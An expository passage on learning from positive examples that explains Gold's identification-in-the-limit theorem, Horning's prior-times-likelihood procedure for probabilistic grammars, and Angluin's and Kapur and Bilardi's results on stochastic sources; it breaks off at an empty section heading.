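# Distributional assumptions that make learning from positive examples possible

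## Why positive examples alone can fail (1967)

Learning from positive examples means inferring a set from items that belong to it, without seeing negative examples, which are items outside it. For instance, a child hears sentences of a language but seldom hears ill-formed ones labeled as such, and an apprentice watches an expert do a job properly. The learner may overgeneralize by choosing a set that contains the whole target set and other items too. Every later example will also belong to this larger set, so no positive example can reveal the mistake.

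E. Mark Gold formalized this worry in a 1967 paper, "Language Identification in the Limit". Gold wanted "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'" (quoted in Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*), and was motivated partly by children's language learning. The main result was that, for most classes of languages anyone would care to learn, no method succeeds on positive examples alone without further assumptions about where the examples come from.

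### Gold's model

In this model, a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet, and a language is any set of strings. The definition doesn't involve grammar, meaning or sentence structure. Johnson (2004) describes the rest of the model in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* as follows.

A text for a language is an infinite sequence that lists every member of the language and nothing else, in any order and with repetitions allowed. A learner is a function that takes the first n items of a text, for any n, and returns a guess at the language. The learner identifies the language in the limit from that text if, after finitely many examples, its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies the language if it does this on every text for the language, and it identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class.

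This definition sets no limit on how many examples the learner may need. It may need ten on one text and ten billion on another, and it gets no signal that it has finished. The definition also applies to classes of languages rather than to single languages. Any single language is trivially learnable by a function that always guesses that language, so the question only becomes interesting when one learner has to be able to learn many possible targets.

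Gold compared texts with a richer kind of evidence, the informant. An informant runs through all the strings over the alphabet, members and non-members alike, and attaches the correct label to each. With an informant a very simple method works. List the candidate languages in some order and always guess the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language ahead of the target disagrees with the target about some string; that string turns up sooner or later, and the learner strikes the wrong language off. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give this argument for every countable collection of languages, provided the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. (Gold also required the learner to be computable, which lowers the ceiling a little. In Johnson's summary an informant then suffices for the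 primitive recursive languages, a very large class, but not for all decidable languages at once.)

The same method can get stuck on a wrong language when it learns from a text. Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, give the example of a target language whose strings are some a's followed by equally many b's. Suppose the language of some a's followed by any number of b's comes earlier in the list. An informant would eventually present aab labelled "non-member", and the learner would reject the broader language. A text never presents non-members, so the learner keeps the broader language permanently.

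Gold proved that putting smaller languages first fixes this for a finite collection. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no usable order.

### All the finite sets and one infinite set

Suppose an alphabet has the single letter a. Let L₁ be {a}, let L₂ be {a, aa}, let L₃ be {a, aa, aaa}, and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of a's. A learner that tried these languages in order from smallest to largest would never reach L∞, because infinitely many finite languages come before it.

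A learner that always guesses exactly the set of strings it has seen will identify every finite Lₙ, since all n strings appear after some finite time. It fails on L∞ because it enlarges its guess forever. A learner that always guesses L∞ identifies L∞ but none of the finite languages. Gold's result implies that no learner can identify both L∞ and every finite Lₙ.

The proof supposes that some learner identifies every finite Lₙ, and builds a text for L∞ on which it fails.

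1. The presenter shows a, and goes on showing a. Continued forever, this is a text for L₁, so at some point the learner must guess L₁.
2. When it does, the presenter shows aa and goes on repeating aa. Both strings have now appeared, so this sequence, continued forever, is a text for L₂. At some point the learner must guess L₂.
3. The presenter then releases aaa and repeats it until the learner guesses L₃, and carries on in the same way without end.

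The resulting sequence contains every string of a's and nothing else, so it is a valid text for L∞. On this text the learner guesses L₁, later L₂, later L₃, and so on. All of these guesses are wrong, so it never settles on L∞. The learner can avoid this only by refusing, at some stage, to guess the finite set that the presenter is waiting for. But then the presenter repeats the same string forever, the target is that finite set, and the learner fails on it.

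The proof covers every learning strategy, because it puts no limit on the learner's memory, computing power or built-in preferences. Consider a cautious learner that keeps guessing L∞ until 1,000 examples in a row have brought nothing new, and only then switches to the set it has seen (Johnson mentions a rule of this kind). The presenter repeats the string *a* until the learner switches, then presents *aa*.

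An informant solves the problem. The learner guesses L∞ until it meets a string labeled "non-member". If that string is eight a's, the target must be one of L₁ to L₇, and the positive examples will determine which.

Gold stated the theorem for any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Such classes include the regular languages, which simple finite machines recognize, and the context-free languages, which linguists and programmers describe with grammars. The same kind of argument also works for some classes with no finite languages. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) apply it to the set of all integers together with every set that omits exactly one integer. None of the smaller sets contains another. The presenter withholds one integer until the learner guesses the set without it,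 then releases that integer and withholds another.

In 1980, Dana Angluin gave the exact condition for a class of languages to be learnable from positive examples. Each language in the class must have a finite "tell-tale" subset, and no other language in the class may contain that subset while lying strictly inside the original language. L∞ has no such subset, because any finite set of strings of a's has a longest member, and the finite language of all strings of a's up to that length contains the whole set.

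### An adaptive presenter or a random source

The presenter in the proof decides when to introduce each new string based on the learner's last guess, so a different learner would need a different text. Nobody actually has to watch the learner, because it is a fixed function and the text that defeats it exists in advance. Johnson treats the talk of peeking into the learner's head as a metaphor. Gold's definition requires the learner to succeed on all texts, including the one constructed to defeat it.

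This is also why the learner can infer so little from a missing string in Gold's setting. Clark and Lappin observe that the presenter may be withholding the string, however short it is and however long the learner has waited.

The alternative is a stochastic source, which draws each example at random, usually independently and from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.). The support of a distribution is the set of items to which it gives positive probability. Kalavasis and colleagues, following Angluin, call a distribution valid if its support is exactly one of the candidate languages. When examples are drawn i.i.d. from a valid distribution, the requirement that every member must appear is met automatically, because with probability one every string in the support appears infinitely often and no string outside it appears.

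Suppose the target is L∞ and the source produces a with probability 1/2, aa with probability 1/4, aaa with probability 1/8, and so on. The presenter began with a long run of a's. Under this source, the chance that the first 50 draws are all a is 1 in 2⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. The source also does not respond to the learner, so it cannot lengthen the run when the learner takes longer to settle on a guess.

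But that calculation requires knowing the probabilities. A source that produces a with probability 0.9999999 could also have L∞ as its support, and 50 a's in a row would then be ordinary. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* that if a learner must succeed for every distribution on the target, it can identify the same collections from random examples as from adversarial ones.

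### What counts as success

With random examples there are two separate choices to make about the goal: what the learner should recover, and how surely.

Recovering the support means identifying the set of items that can occur, which is what Gold asked for. Recovering the whole distribution also means finding the probability of each item. A learner can get the support right and know nothing about frequencies, because a source that produces a and aa equally often has the same support as one that produces a 99 times in 100 and aa the rest of the time. An exact description of the distribution determines the support, but a close approximation does not. For example, moving one thousandth of the probability onto aaa barely changes the distribution, but it changes the language from L₂ to L₃.

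Alexander Clark points out in his thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* that the observed frequencies in a sample converge to the true probabilities, by the law of large numbers. A learner who reports those frequencies when the target is L∞ will therefore get arbitrarily close to the true distribution. But any sample contains finitely many strings, so the reported distribution has finite support and is wrong at every step. In *Identification of Probabilities* (2017), Vitányi and Chater set the stricter goal of identifying the exact distribution from independent draws.

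A learner's success can be held to a weaker or a stronger probabilistic standard. Kalavasis and colleagues use the weaker one, which requires the probability that the guess after n draws is wrong to go to zero as n grows. The stronger standard requires the learner to be right almost surely from some point on, meaning that with probability one over the infinite sequence of draws, it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. This is Gold's criterion, except that the learner may fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. The stronger standard implies the weaker, but the converse is false.

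Clark's thesis illustrates this with coins. If the tosses are independent and the n-th coin comes up heads with probability 1/n, heads become increasingly rare, but with probability one they never stop, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The expected number of heads is about 14 in the first million tosses and about 28 in the first trillion. If the n-th coin instead comes up heads with probability 1/2ⁿ, the sum is 1, and with probability one the heads eventually stop. If each head represents a wrong guess, the two cases show the difference between the two standards. Mehrotra and colleagues use the general fact behind the second case, the Borel–Cantelli lemma: if the error probabilities at successive steps have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many errors occur.

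### Evidence from absence

When examples are sampled at random, likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data, can serve in place of negative examples. In a small example from Clark and Lappin, five types of sentence might exist, and the learner has seen only three. A hypothesis that allows just those three can give each a probability of 1/3, while one that allows all five equally gives each 1/5 and assigns the remaining 2/5 to types that never appear. Each new example favors the narrow hypothesis by a factor of 5/3, which after 20 examples comes to more than 27,000. Similarly, if 50 draws of strings of a's produce only a and aa, then a source confined to those two strings, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, makes the data about 1.8 million times more probable than the halving source described above. The absence of aaa is then evidence that the language excludes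 it, even though the learner was never told so. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence.

The gain comes from the assumption about the source of the examples, not from comparing likelihoods. A learner that compares likelihoods is still a function from examples to guesses, so Gold's theorem applies to it, as Johnson argues against several of Gold's critics, and an adaptive presenter will defeat it. Each hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the examples, since a set alone doesn't determine their likelihood. With infinitely many hypotheses, maximum likelihood tends to pick the one that memorizes the sample, so the learner needs some constraint to prevent this. James Horning showed in 1969 that probabilistic grammars are learnable under conditions like these.

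An expert's demonstration is also a positive example. It is a recorded trajectory, the sequence of states and actions as the expert does a task, and the target set consists of all the acceptable ways to do that task. A competent driver's trip across town belongs to that set. Nobody records the trips the driver rightly refused to make, so no demonstration will contradict a learner who concludes that every possible trip is acceptable, just as no string of a's contradicts L∞. To rule out any trips, the learner has to draw conclusions from which ones are missing, for instance by treating the recorded trips as random draws from an expert distribution, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has done since 2008. But a trip can be missing because the driver preferred another route. If 200 trips never cross a certain bridge, the bridge may be closed to cars or just out of the way.

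## Horning's proof for probabilistic grammars (1969)

Two years after Gold's theorem, a group at Stanford was looking for ways around it. One way is to weaken the criterion for success. In *Grammatical Complexity and Inference*, Feldman, Gips and colleagues (1969) kept Gold's arbitrary order of presentation but limited how often any string may repeat. They required only that the learner eventually reject each wrong grammar for good, which it can do without ever settling on a single grammar.

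The other way is to assume more about the source, as Horning (1969) did in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*. Suppose the sentences are drawn independently from one of a known list of probabilistic grammars. Then a learner that weighs each grammar's prior probability against its fit to the data will guess a grammar with the right distribution, with probability approaching one as the sample grows.

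### What Horning assumed

A grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols until only letters of the alphabet remain. A probabilistic grammar also attaches a probability to each alternative that a rule offers. Horning's running example is a grammar that Jerome Feldman had inferred from a small sample. Every derivation starts from S, and the three alternatives in each rule are equally likely:

- S becomes b, bS or aA.
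- A becomes a, bA or aS.

To produce baa, S becomes bS, the new S becomes aA, and A becomes a. Each of the three choices has probability 1/3, so baa has probability 1/27. The symbol A appears when the number of a's so far is odd, and a sentence can end only when its total number of a's is even. The grammar therefore generates exactly the non-empty strings with an even number of a's, and each such string of n letters has probability 1/3ⁿ.

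The natural alternative is the universal grammar, in which S becomes a, b, aS or bS, each with probability 1/4. It generates every non-empty string of a's and b's, and each string of n letters has probability 1/4ⁿ. A learner that chooses the universal grammar when the target is the even-a's language has overgeneralized.

Horning assumes that the source is one of a countable list of such grammars, with all their probabilities filled in. Allowing arbitrary real numbers would make the list uncountable, so the thesis restricts the probabilities to fractions. This is a much stronger assumption than a valid distribution, which only has to have the right support. Here each candidate comes with an exact prediction of how often every sentence should appear. (A later theorem, which *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) sets out, covers all computable distributions.)

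Each grammar also has a prior probability, which the learner can compute. The list runs roughly from high prior to low, in the sense that for any threshold, the learner can compute a point in the list after which every prior is below that threshold.

Finally, the sentences are i.i.d. draws from the source. Horning calls this "the really strong condition". He judges it almost certainly true of photographs of particle tracks in bubble chambers, which physicists hoped to describe with grammars, and thinks it may be a good approximation for speech. For other applications it is false. For example, someone who deliberately makes up a sample will probably give each string about once, with the most likely strings first, so the frequencies will be poor evidence about the source.

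### Prior times likelihood

A learner that picks the simplest grammar that generates all the examples would never choose one more complex than the universal grammar, which is very simple and generates any sample. Picking the grammar with the highest likelihood would instead lead the learner to memorize the sample.

Horning scores a grammar by multiplying its prior probability by the likelihood of the sample under that grammar. By Bayes' theorem, this product is proportional to the grammar's probability given the data. In bits, a probability p becomes −log₂ p, and the best grammar has the lowest total. The universal grammar takes few bits to state but many to encode each sentence, while a grammar that just lists the sample takes few bits per sentence but many to state.

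Horning defines the prior with a "grammar-grammar", a probabilistic grammar whose sentences are grammars. The prior of a grammar is the probability of deriving it from the grammar-grammar. Grammars with longer rules or more alternatives take more choices to derive, so they have a lower prior.

Feldman's sample consisted of ten strings with 32 letters in total: b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa and aabb. Each letter takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits under the universal grammar and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits under Feldman's.

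| | Universal grammar | Feldman's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the grammar (Horning's count) | 15 bits | 23 bits |
| Deriving the sample | 64 bits | 32 log₂ 3 ≈ 50.72 bits |
| Total | 79 bits | 73.72 bits |

Horning rounded log₂ 3 down to 1.58 and reported odds of about 44 to 1 in favor of Feldman's grammar. Without rounding, the odds are 2⁵⁶/3³², or about 39 to 1. The count of bits needed to state each grammar also mistakenly omits the choice of symbol on the left of each rule. Including those choices brings the counts to 16 and 25 bits and the odds to about 19 to 1, still in favor of Feldman's grammar.

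As long as every string has an even number of a's, each additional letter multiplies the odds in favor of the narrower grammar by 4/3. This is the indirect negative evidence described in the previous section. With Horning's figures, the broader grammar starts 8 bits ahead and falls behind at the 20th letter.

Feldman and colleagues compared the same two grammars with a different encoding scheme. It assigns 12 bits to the universal grammar and 28 to the even-a's grammar, so it takes 39 letters for the even-a's grammar to become the preferred one. Feldman's 32-letter sample would have been too short.

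They also tried dividing the number of bits needed to encode the sample by the sample's length, which keeps that term bounded, and found that the learner could then stay with the universal grammar forever. Suppose the target contains every string of a's and b's except one long string of a's. A grammar for it needs extra rules to count the a's, and these add a fixed amount to its score. But the universal grammar uses only 2 bits per letter, so another grammar can lower the average by at most 2 bits, however large the sample, which is too little to offset the extra rules. In Horning's score, the reduction grows with the sample and eventually outweighs any fixed amount added by the rules.

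### A search that stops

The list contains infinitely many grammars, so a learner can't score them all. Horning's "enumerative Bayesean procedure" finds the best one for a given sample after a finite search. The procedure works as follows.

1. Go down the list to the first grammar that generates every string in the sample.
2. Compute this grammar's score, prior times likelihood. Call it δ.
3. Compute a point in the list after which every grammar has a prior below δ.
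4. Score all the grammars from the one found in step 1 up to that point, and guess the one with the highest score, taking the earliest if there is a tie.

Step 1 must succeed because the source is on the list. The search can stop where it does because a likelihood is never more than 1, so a grammar with a prior below δ also has a score below δ and cannot score higher than the grammar already found.

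In the example, if the universal grammar comes up first, δ is 2⁻⁷⁹, and the learner has to consider every grammar with a prior at least that large. Horning tightens this bound. No distribution can give ten different strings, in a given order, a likelihood above (1/10)¹⁰, or about 2⁻³³. A grammar with a prior below about 2⁻⁴⁶ therefore cannot beat the universal grammar, and the learner can stop much sooner.

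### Why the right grammar wins

Theorem V.7 is the main result of the thesis. For any factor N and any small probability ε, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the right grammar scores at least N times as high as every grammar with a different distribution. The case N = 1 shows how the proof works.

Write p* for the prior of the right grammar G*, and p for the prior of a rival G. For a sample S, let r be the rival's score divided by the right grammar's score:

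r = p · P(S|G) / (p* · P(S|G*)).

The rival does at least as well as G* when r is at least 1. The chance of this is at most the average of r over samples drawn from G*, and also at most the average of √r, because neither r nor √r is ever negative, and when r is at least 1, so is √r. The proof uses the average of r for rivals with low priors and the average of √r for the others.

**The low-prior tail.** Averaging r weights each sample by P(S|G*), which cancels the same factor in the denominator. This leaves p/p* times a sum of the rival's own probabilities, which is at most 1, so the average is at most p/p*. Because the priors have a finite sum, Horning can cut the list at a point where the remaining priors total less than εp*/2. The chance that any of these infinitely many rivals is ahead is then less than ε/2 at every sample size.

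**The finite set.** Only finitely many rivals come before the cut. For each of them the average of √r, after k independent sentences, is at most

√(p/p*) · ρᵏ, where ρ = Σₓ √(P(x|G) · P(x|G*)).

The sum runs over all sentences x. Because the sentences are drawn independently, the sum over whole samples factors into k copies of this sum. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and is less than 1 otherwise, in which case the bound shrinks geometrically as the sample grows. With only finitely many rivals, some sample size brings their combined bound below ε/2 as well.

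For the universal grammar against the even-a's grammar, ρ is (1 + √3)/4, about 0.683. Horning's 8-bit difference in priors contributes a factor of √256 = 16. The chance that the universal grammar's posterior probability is still at least as high as the even-a's grammar's is therefore at most 35% after ten sentences and 0.8% after twenty.

Neither bound is enough alone. The bound on the average of r doesn't shrink with more data, so it can't rule out a rival whose prior is higher than p*. The square-root bound does shrink, but infinitely many rivals may include some with ρ arbitrarily close to 1, in which case no single sample size rules out all of them.

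### Convergence in probability and almost surely

Horning concludes in Corollary V.9 that the probability of a wrong guess falls below any ε once the sample is large enough. This is convergence in probability, the weaker of the two standards in the previous section, so it does not establish whether the wrong guesses ever stop.

People often credit Horning with the stronger result. Clark's thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, presents a proof of identification with probability one as Horning's, but takes it from a 1986 book by Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, and the proof uses a different learner. This learner uses the known distribution for each language to calculate how many examples it needs before the early strings of the early languages have very probably appeared. It then picks the first language on its list that agrees with the sample about those strings. It doesn't compare likelihoods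 or need a prior.

Horning's own procedure also meets the stronger standard, but proving this takes a further argument. The argument is easy for the finite set of rivals, because the error bounds for each one at sample sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on form a geometric series with a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, each of these rivals is almost surely level or ahead at only finitely many sample sizes.

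The tail is harder because its bound is ε/2 at every sample size, so the sum of the bounds over all sample sizes is infinite. We can instead use the ratio of the total score of all the rivals in the tail to the score of the right grammar. When the sentences come from the right grammar, the expected value of this ratio after the next sentence is never higher than its current value, which makes the ratio a nonnegative supermartingale. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavorable game. A gambler who starts with one cent and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a dollar. Similarly, the ratio starts below ε/2, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is below ε/2.

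So with probability at least 1 − ε/2, no rival in the tail ever catches up, and the procedure makes only finitely many wrong guesses. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the number of wrong guesses is almost surely finite.

### Loosening the assumptions about the source

Horning remarks that the sentences need not be independent as long as their relative frequencies converge to the right values, and says that a nearly identical proof would work, but doesn't write it out. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives such a proof for the other learner, replacing independence with the requirement that the source be stationary and ergodic. This means roughly that its statistics don't drift and that long-run frequencies match probabilities. The requirement is a more plausible assumption about what a child hears, because sentences in a conversation depend on one another. The requirement still rules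 out a source that picks one sentence at random and repeats it forever.

The theorem also holds when a known fraction of the strings are errors drawn from a known noise distribution. Mixing the same noise into two different distributions leaves them different, unless everything is noise, so the proof still applies. But the learner can no longer reject a grammar for failing to generate one of the strings, because that string may be an error.

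### What the prior does, and what no sample can settle

The prior affects how fast the learner converges but not which grammar it converges to. In the proof, a low prior for the right grammar pushes the cut further down the list and makes the bounds larger, but more data overcomes both effects. The two ways of assigning a prior to the even-a's grammar led to the same choice after 20 letters and after 39. Horning notes that one could assign priors almost arbitrarily, for instance by halving them at each step down the list, without preventing convergence. The right grammar must, however, have a nonzero prior.

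A second claim in the thesis does depend on the prior. Horning shows that at every sample size the procedure has the best possible chance of guessing the correct grammar, but only if the prior probabilities equal the actual frequencies with which the grammars occur as sources.

More data can't distinguish two grammars that agree on the probability of every sentence, which Horning calls stochastically equivalent. For example, in one grammar S becomes a or bSS. In another, S becomes a or AB, where A always becomes b and B always becomes SS. If the two alternatives for S have the same probabilities in both grammars, so does every sentence. But only the second grammar groups the two S's into a unit. This difference would matter to a linguist who wants to know how the parts of a sentence fit together.

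Horning defines the "best" grammar as the one with the highest prior among those equivalent to the source, and the procedure never guesses any of the others. The learner recovers the source's distribution, and therefore its language, from the data, but only the prior determines which of the equivalent grammars it chooses.

### Unknown rule probabilities

The list cannot realistically include the exact probability of every alternative in advance, so Chapter VII of the thesis treats these probabilities as free parameters, which the learner estimates along with the rules.

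With a uniform prior, the estimated probability of an alternative is the number of times it was used plus one, divided by the number of times the rule was applied plus the number of alternatives. Horning illustrates this with a rule in which S becomes t or hS, so that each sentence is zero or more heads (h) followed by a tail (t). After a single t, the raw frequency gives t a probability of 1, which makes h impossible, while the uniform prior gives t a probability of 2/3. After 600 t's in 1,000 choices, the raw frequency is 0.6000 and the uniform prior gives 0.5998. Even a strong prior belief that the coin is fair gives 0.5909.

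To score a set of rules, the learner averages the likelihood over all possible values of their probabilities, weighted by the prior on those values. This averaging penalizes extra free probabilities, which Horning didn't expect. Among the grammars that can match the source, each additional free probability divides the score by a factor that grows like √k, where k is the number of sentences. At 10,000 sentences the factor is about 100, or 6.6 bits, ignoring a constant.

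In the long run this outweighs any fixed difference in the complexity of the rules. The procedure therefore converges to a grammar with the fewest free probabilities among those that can match the source, even if its rules look more complicated. Horning only sketches the derivation, for samples whose frequencies converge.

The estimated probabilities approach the true ones but may never equal them. An approximation is still enough to identify the language exactly, because the rules alone determine which sentences are possible.

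### The cost of enumeration

Horning implemented the procedure in LISP on an IBM 360/67 and found it disappointingly slow. Scoring the grammars took seconds, but nearly all the work was in listing them and testing whether they generated the sample.

The number of possible grammars grows extremely fast with the number of rewritable symbols. For a two-letter alphabet and grammars like the two above, in which each alternative is a single letter or a letter followed by one symbol, Horning's formula gives 16 grammars with one rewritable symbol, 4,096 with two, about 17 million with three and about 1.1 trillion with four. Between several hundred and a few thousand grammars are no more complex than Feldman's, depending on the measure of complexity, and only about 20 of those generate all ten strings in the sample.

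Horning reduced the work by building larger grammars out of smaller ones. Merging two symbols of a grammar never removes a sentence from its language. So if a grammar fails to generate the sample, every grammar made by splitting one of its symbols in two also fails, and the program can skip them.

With this improvement, a three-minute run learned the language of odd-length strings of a's from seven examples. The longest run took 45 minutes and targeted the strings of a's whose length is one more than a multiple of three, a language whose grammar needs three rewritable symbols. The program found the right grammar but scored it 3.7 bits worse than the universal grammar. About two more strings would have put the right grammar ahead, but the next string set off another round of splitting, which took up the last two thirds of the run.

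Horning thought that no improvement in the search would be enough for a grammar as large as that of the programming language ALGOL 60, and he called the sample size needed to make that grammar preferred "staggering". Stolcke and Omohundro (1994), in *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging*, credit Horning with the first Bayesian treatment of the trade-off between a grammar's complexity and its fit, but judge the enumeration infeasible in practice.

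Horning's score has lasted much better than his search. In *One Model for the Learning of Language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2017) use prior times likelihood to choose among small programs that generate strings. Their test languages include one whose strings are some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's, which no context-free grammar can generate. Their learner also penalizes a hypothesis by a large fixed amount for a string it cannot produce, whereas Horning's basic procedure would reject the hypothesis.

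## Why random sampling alone is not enough (from 1988)

Horning's theorem assumes that the sentences are independent random draws and that the learner has a list of candidate distributions that includes the true one. In a 1988 technical report, Dana Angluin showed how much depends on the second assumption. A learner that knows which distribution goes with each language can identify practically any family of languages, but one that knows only that the examples are independent draws from some valid distribution can identify exactly the families that are identifiable from Gold's texts.

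### When the learner knows the distribution

Suppose a program can list the candidate languages and check whether a string belongs to any one of them. Suppose each language also has one distribution, whose support is exactly that language, and a single program computes the probability of any string in any of the languages. Then some learner identifies every language on the list almost surely. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein published a result of this kind in a 1986 book, and Angluin's report also contains one. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives a proof that follows the book and describes the learner explicitly.

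1. Put all strings in order, shortest first. A sample agrees with a language "through n" if, among the first n strings, it contains every one that belongs to the language and none that doesn't.
2. Suppose L is the target. Strings outside L never appear, so the sample can disagree with L only by lacking some string. If the rarest member of L among the first n strings has probability p, the chance that any of these members is still missing after m examples is at most n(1 − p)ᵐ.
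3. The learner knows p, so it can compute how many examples bring this bound below 1/2ⁿ. Let d(n) be the largest number of examples needed for any of the first n languages on the list.
4. After m examples, the learner finds the largest n for which d(n) is at most m. It guesses the first language on the list that agrees with the sample through n.

Once the first n languages include the target, the chance that the target disagrees with the sample at stage n is below 1/2ⁿ. These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the target almost surely disagrees at only finitely many stages. Only finitely many wrong languages come before the target on the list, and each differs from it on some string. Once n has passed those strings and the last stage where the target disagrees, the target is the first language that agrees with the sample, and the guess never changes again.

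For example, suppose the languages of strings of a's are listed as L∞, L₁, L₂ and so on. The source for L∞ produces strings of length 1, 2, 3, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and the source for each finite language produces all its strings with equal probability. The bound in step 2 then gives d(3) = 24, d(4) = 65 and d(5) = 160. If 24 examples include a and aa but not aaa, the learner guesses L₂. This is a mistake if the target is L∞, but 24 draws from the source for L∞ omit aaa only about 4% of the time.

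Knowing the probabilities lets the learner use a text much like an informant. After d(n) examples, the learner can treat any early string that has not appeared as if it were labeled "non-member", and then go through the list of candidate languages as Gold's informant learner does. Some of these inferred labels will be wrong, but almost surely only finitely many.

The same proof works if a language appears on the list several times with different distributions, because the learner can treat each pairing as a separate candidate. The list must therefore include the true distribution, but the learner doesn't have to know which one it is. Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, remarks that fixing the distribution in advance makes it possible to identify every set whose members a program can list, "while straying greatly from Gold's model". Rossmanith instead requires the learner to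 succeed for every distribution, which is the case Angluin's negative result covers.

### When any valid distribution is possible

Suppose fifty examples all have length three or less. If the target is L∞ and the source is the halving source, 7/8 of the probability lies on those lengths, so the chance of such a sample is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.0013. A learner designed for the halving source can therefore reasonably reject L∞ and guess L₃. But another valid source for L∞ could put 99.9% of its probability on the first three lengths and spread the remaining 0.1% over all the longer strings. The chance of such a sample is then 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, so the fifty examples provide almost no evidence about whether longer strings belong to the language.

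More examples don't remove the problem. If strings of length four or more have a total probability of one in 20 million, a million draws will include none of them with probability 0.95.

This alone doesn't make identification impossible, because any fixed source for L∞ will eventually produce a longer string. To prevent identification permanently, the source has to delay each new string as Gold's presenter did, but without observing the learner, and a single fixed distribution can do this.

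The cautious learner waits for 1,000 examples in a row with nothing new before it switches from L∞ to the set it has seen. It fails on the following distribution.

1. Give a nearly all the probability, leaving 1 in 100,000 for everything longer. With probability about 0.99, the learner sees only a for its first thousand or so examples and guesses L₁.
2. Give aa nearly all of that remainder, leaving 1 in 50 million for everything longer. After 500,000 examples, aa has very probably appeared and nothing longer has. The learner's guess is then L₂ with probability about 0.98.
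3. Give aaa nearly all of what is left, with a remainder so small that the learner will very probably guess L₃ before anything longer appears. Continue in the same way for every length.

Every string of a's has a positive probability, so this is a valid distribution for L∞. But there are infinitely many sample sizes at which the learner is very probably wrong.

The construction works against any learner. A learner either fails to identify Lₖ or, at some sample size, guesses Lₖ with high probability. In the second case, draws that contain only the first k strings look exactly like draws from a source for Lₖ, so the distribution only has to make the longer strings rare enough that they are unlikely to appear by that sample size.

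Angluin's theorem extends this to every countable class that is not identifiable from all texts. As Kalavasis and colleagues state it, for every learner there is a language in the class and a valid distribution for it on which the learner fails with probability at least 1/3. Kapur and Bilardi's *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input* tightened this bound for indexed families, which are lists of languages with one program that decides membership in all of them. If a learner succeeds with probability above 1/2 for every distribution, the family is already learnable from all texts.

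The example of strings of a's shows why 1/2 is the threshold. Suppose a learner tosses a coin before seeing any examples. If it lands heads, the learner always guesses L∞, and if it lands tails, the learner always guesses the set of strings seen so far. This learner succeeds with probability 1/2 for any target and source. A learner that did better would have to succeed on every finite language with probability above 1/2, but the construction would then make it fail on L∞ with probability at least 1/2.

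The impossibility holds even for computable distributions, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out, so requiring that a computer be able to simulate the source doesn't help. In the case of the strings of a's, a computer can construct the misleading distribution if the learner is a program. It simulates the learner on draws from a source for Lₖ, raises the number of draws until the learner guesses Lₖ with high enough probability, and then sets the probability left for the longer strings.

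This is consistent with the positive theorem, whose learner succeeds on infinitely many computable distributions. That learner works from a list of distributions, and the one that makes it fail is not on the list. It also follows that no program can list all the computable distributions. If one could, the learner from the 1986 book would use the list to identify every target, including the one on which the construction makes it fail.

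### A minimum probability for each string

The misleading distribution works only if longer strings can be made arbitrarily rare. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) rules this out without fixing the distribution. It assumes a procedure that computes a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language that contains it. The learner then knows, for instance, that if aaa belongs to the language, it makes up at least one example in a thousand in the long run. Under this assumption, the paper's method can learn, with probability one, any family of languages whose membership tests can be listed by a program.

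The proof from the 1986 book shows why a lower bound is enough. The learner in that proof uses the distributions only to find p, the probability of the rarest early string, and then uses p to calculate how many examples to wait for. If it uses a lower bound in place of p, it waits longer than necessary, but the error probabilities still have a finite sum.

Suppose a string of k a's has a probability of at least 1/10ᵏ in every language that contains it. The learner then needs 3,177 examples before it judges the first three strings, compared with 24 when the halving source was known. But it succeeds on every source that respects the bound. The distribution on which the cautious learner failed violates the bound, because it gave aa a probability of about 1 in 100,000 and the bound requires at least 1 in 100.

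The assumption is much weaker than Horning's, since it leaves almost everything about the frequencies open. But someone still has to know in advance how rare a legitimate item can be, and if the bound is set too high, the learner will exclude rare items that belong to the target. Clark and Lappin (2009) later used lower bounds of this kind in an account of children's language learning. They show that the bounds let a learner simulate a limited number of membership queries, which are questions about whether a particular string is in the language. Their account also allows for some ungrammatical strings in what the child hears.

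Kapur and Bilardi mention a variant for sources whose probabilities rise or fall steadily along a known ordering of the strings. Suppose the probabilities never rise, and the learner has seen aaaaa fifty times but has never seen aaa. If aaa were in the language, it would be at least as common as aaaaa, and the chance that the first fifty appearances of either string would all be aaaaa is at most 1 in 2⁵⁰. So aaa is almost certainly not in the language. But the learner can only rule out a string this way after seeing one that comes later in the ordering, so it can't tell L₂ from L∞ when only a and aa have appeared. The misleading distribution constructed above has steadily falling probabilities, so this assumption doesn't exclude it.

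A more elaborate version of their learner uses a probabilistic form of Angluin's tell-tale sets, the finite subsets that rule out every smaller candidate. Angluin's own learner is a special case that works on all texts and needs no knowledge of probabilities.

### How fast the error falls

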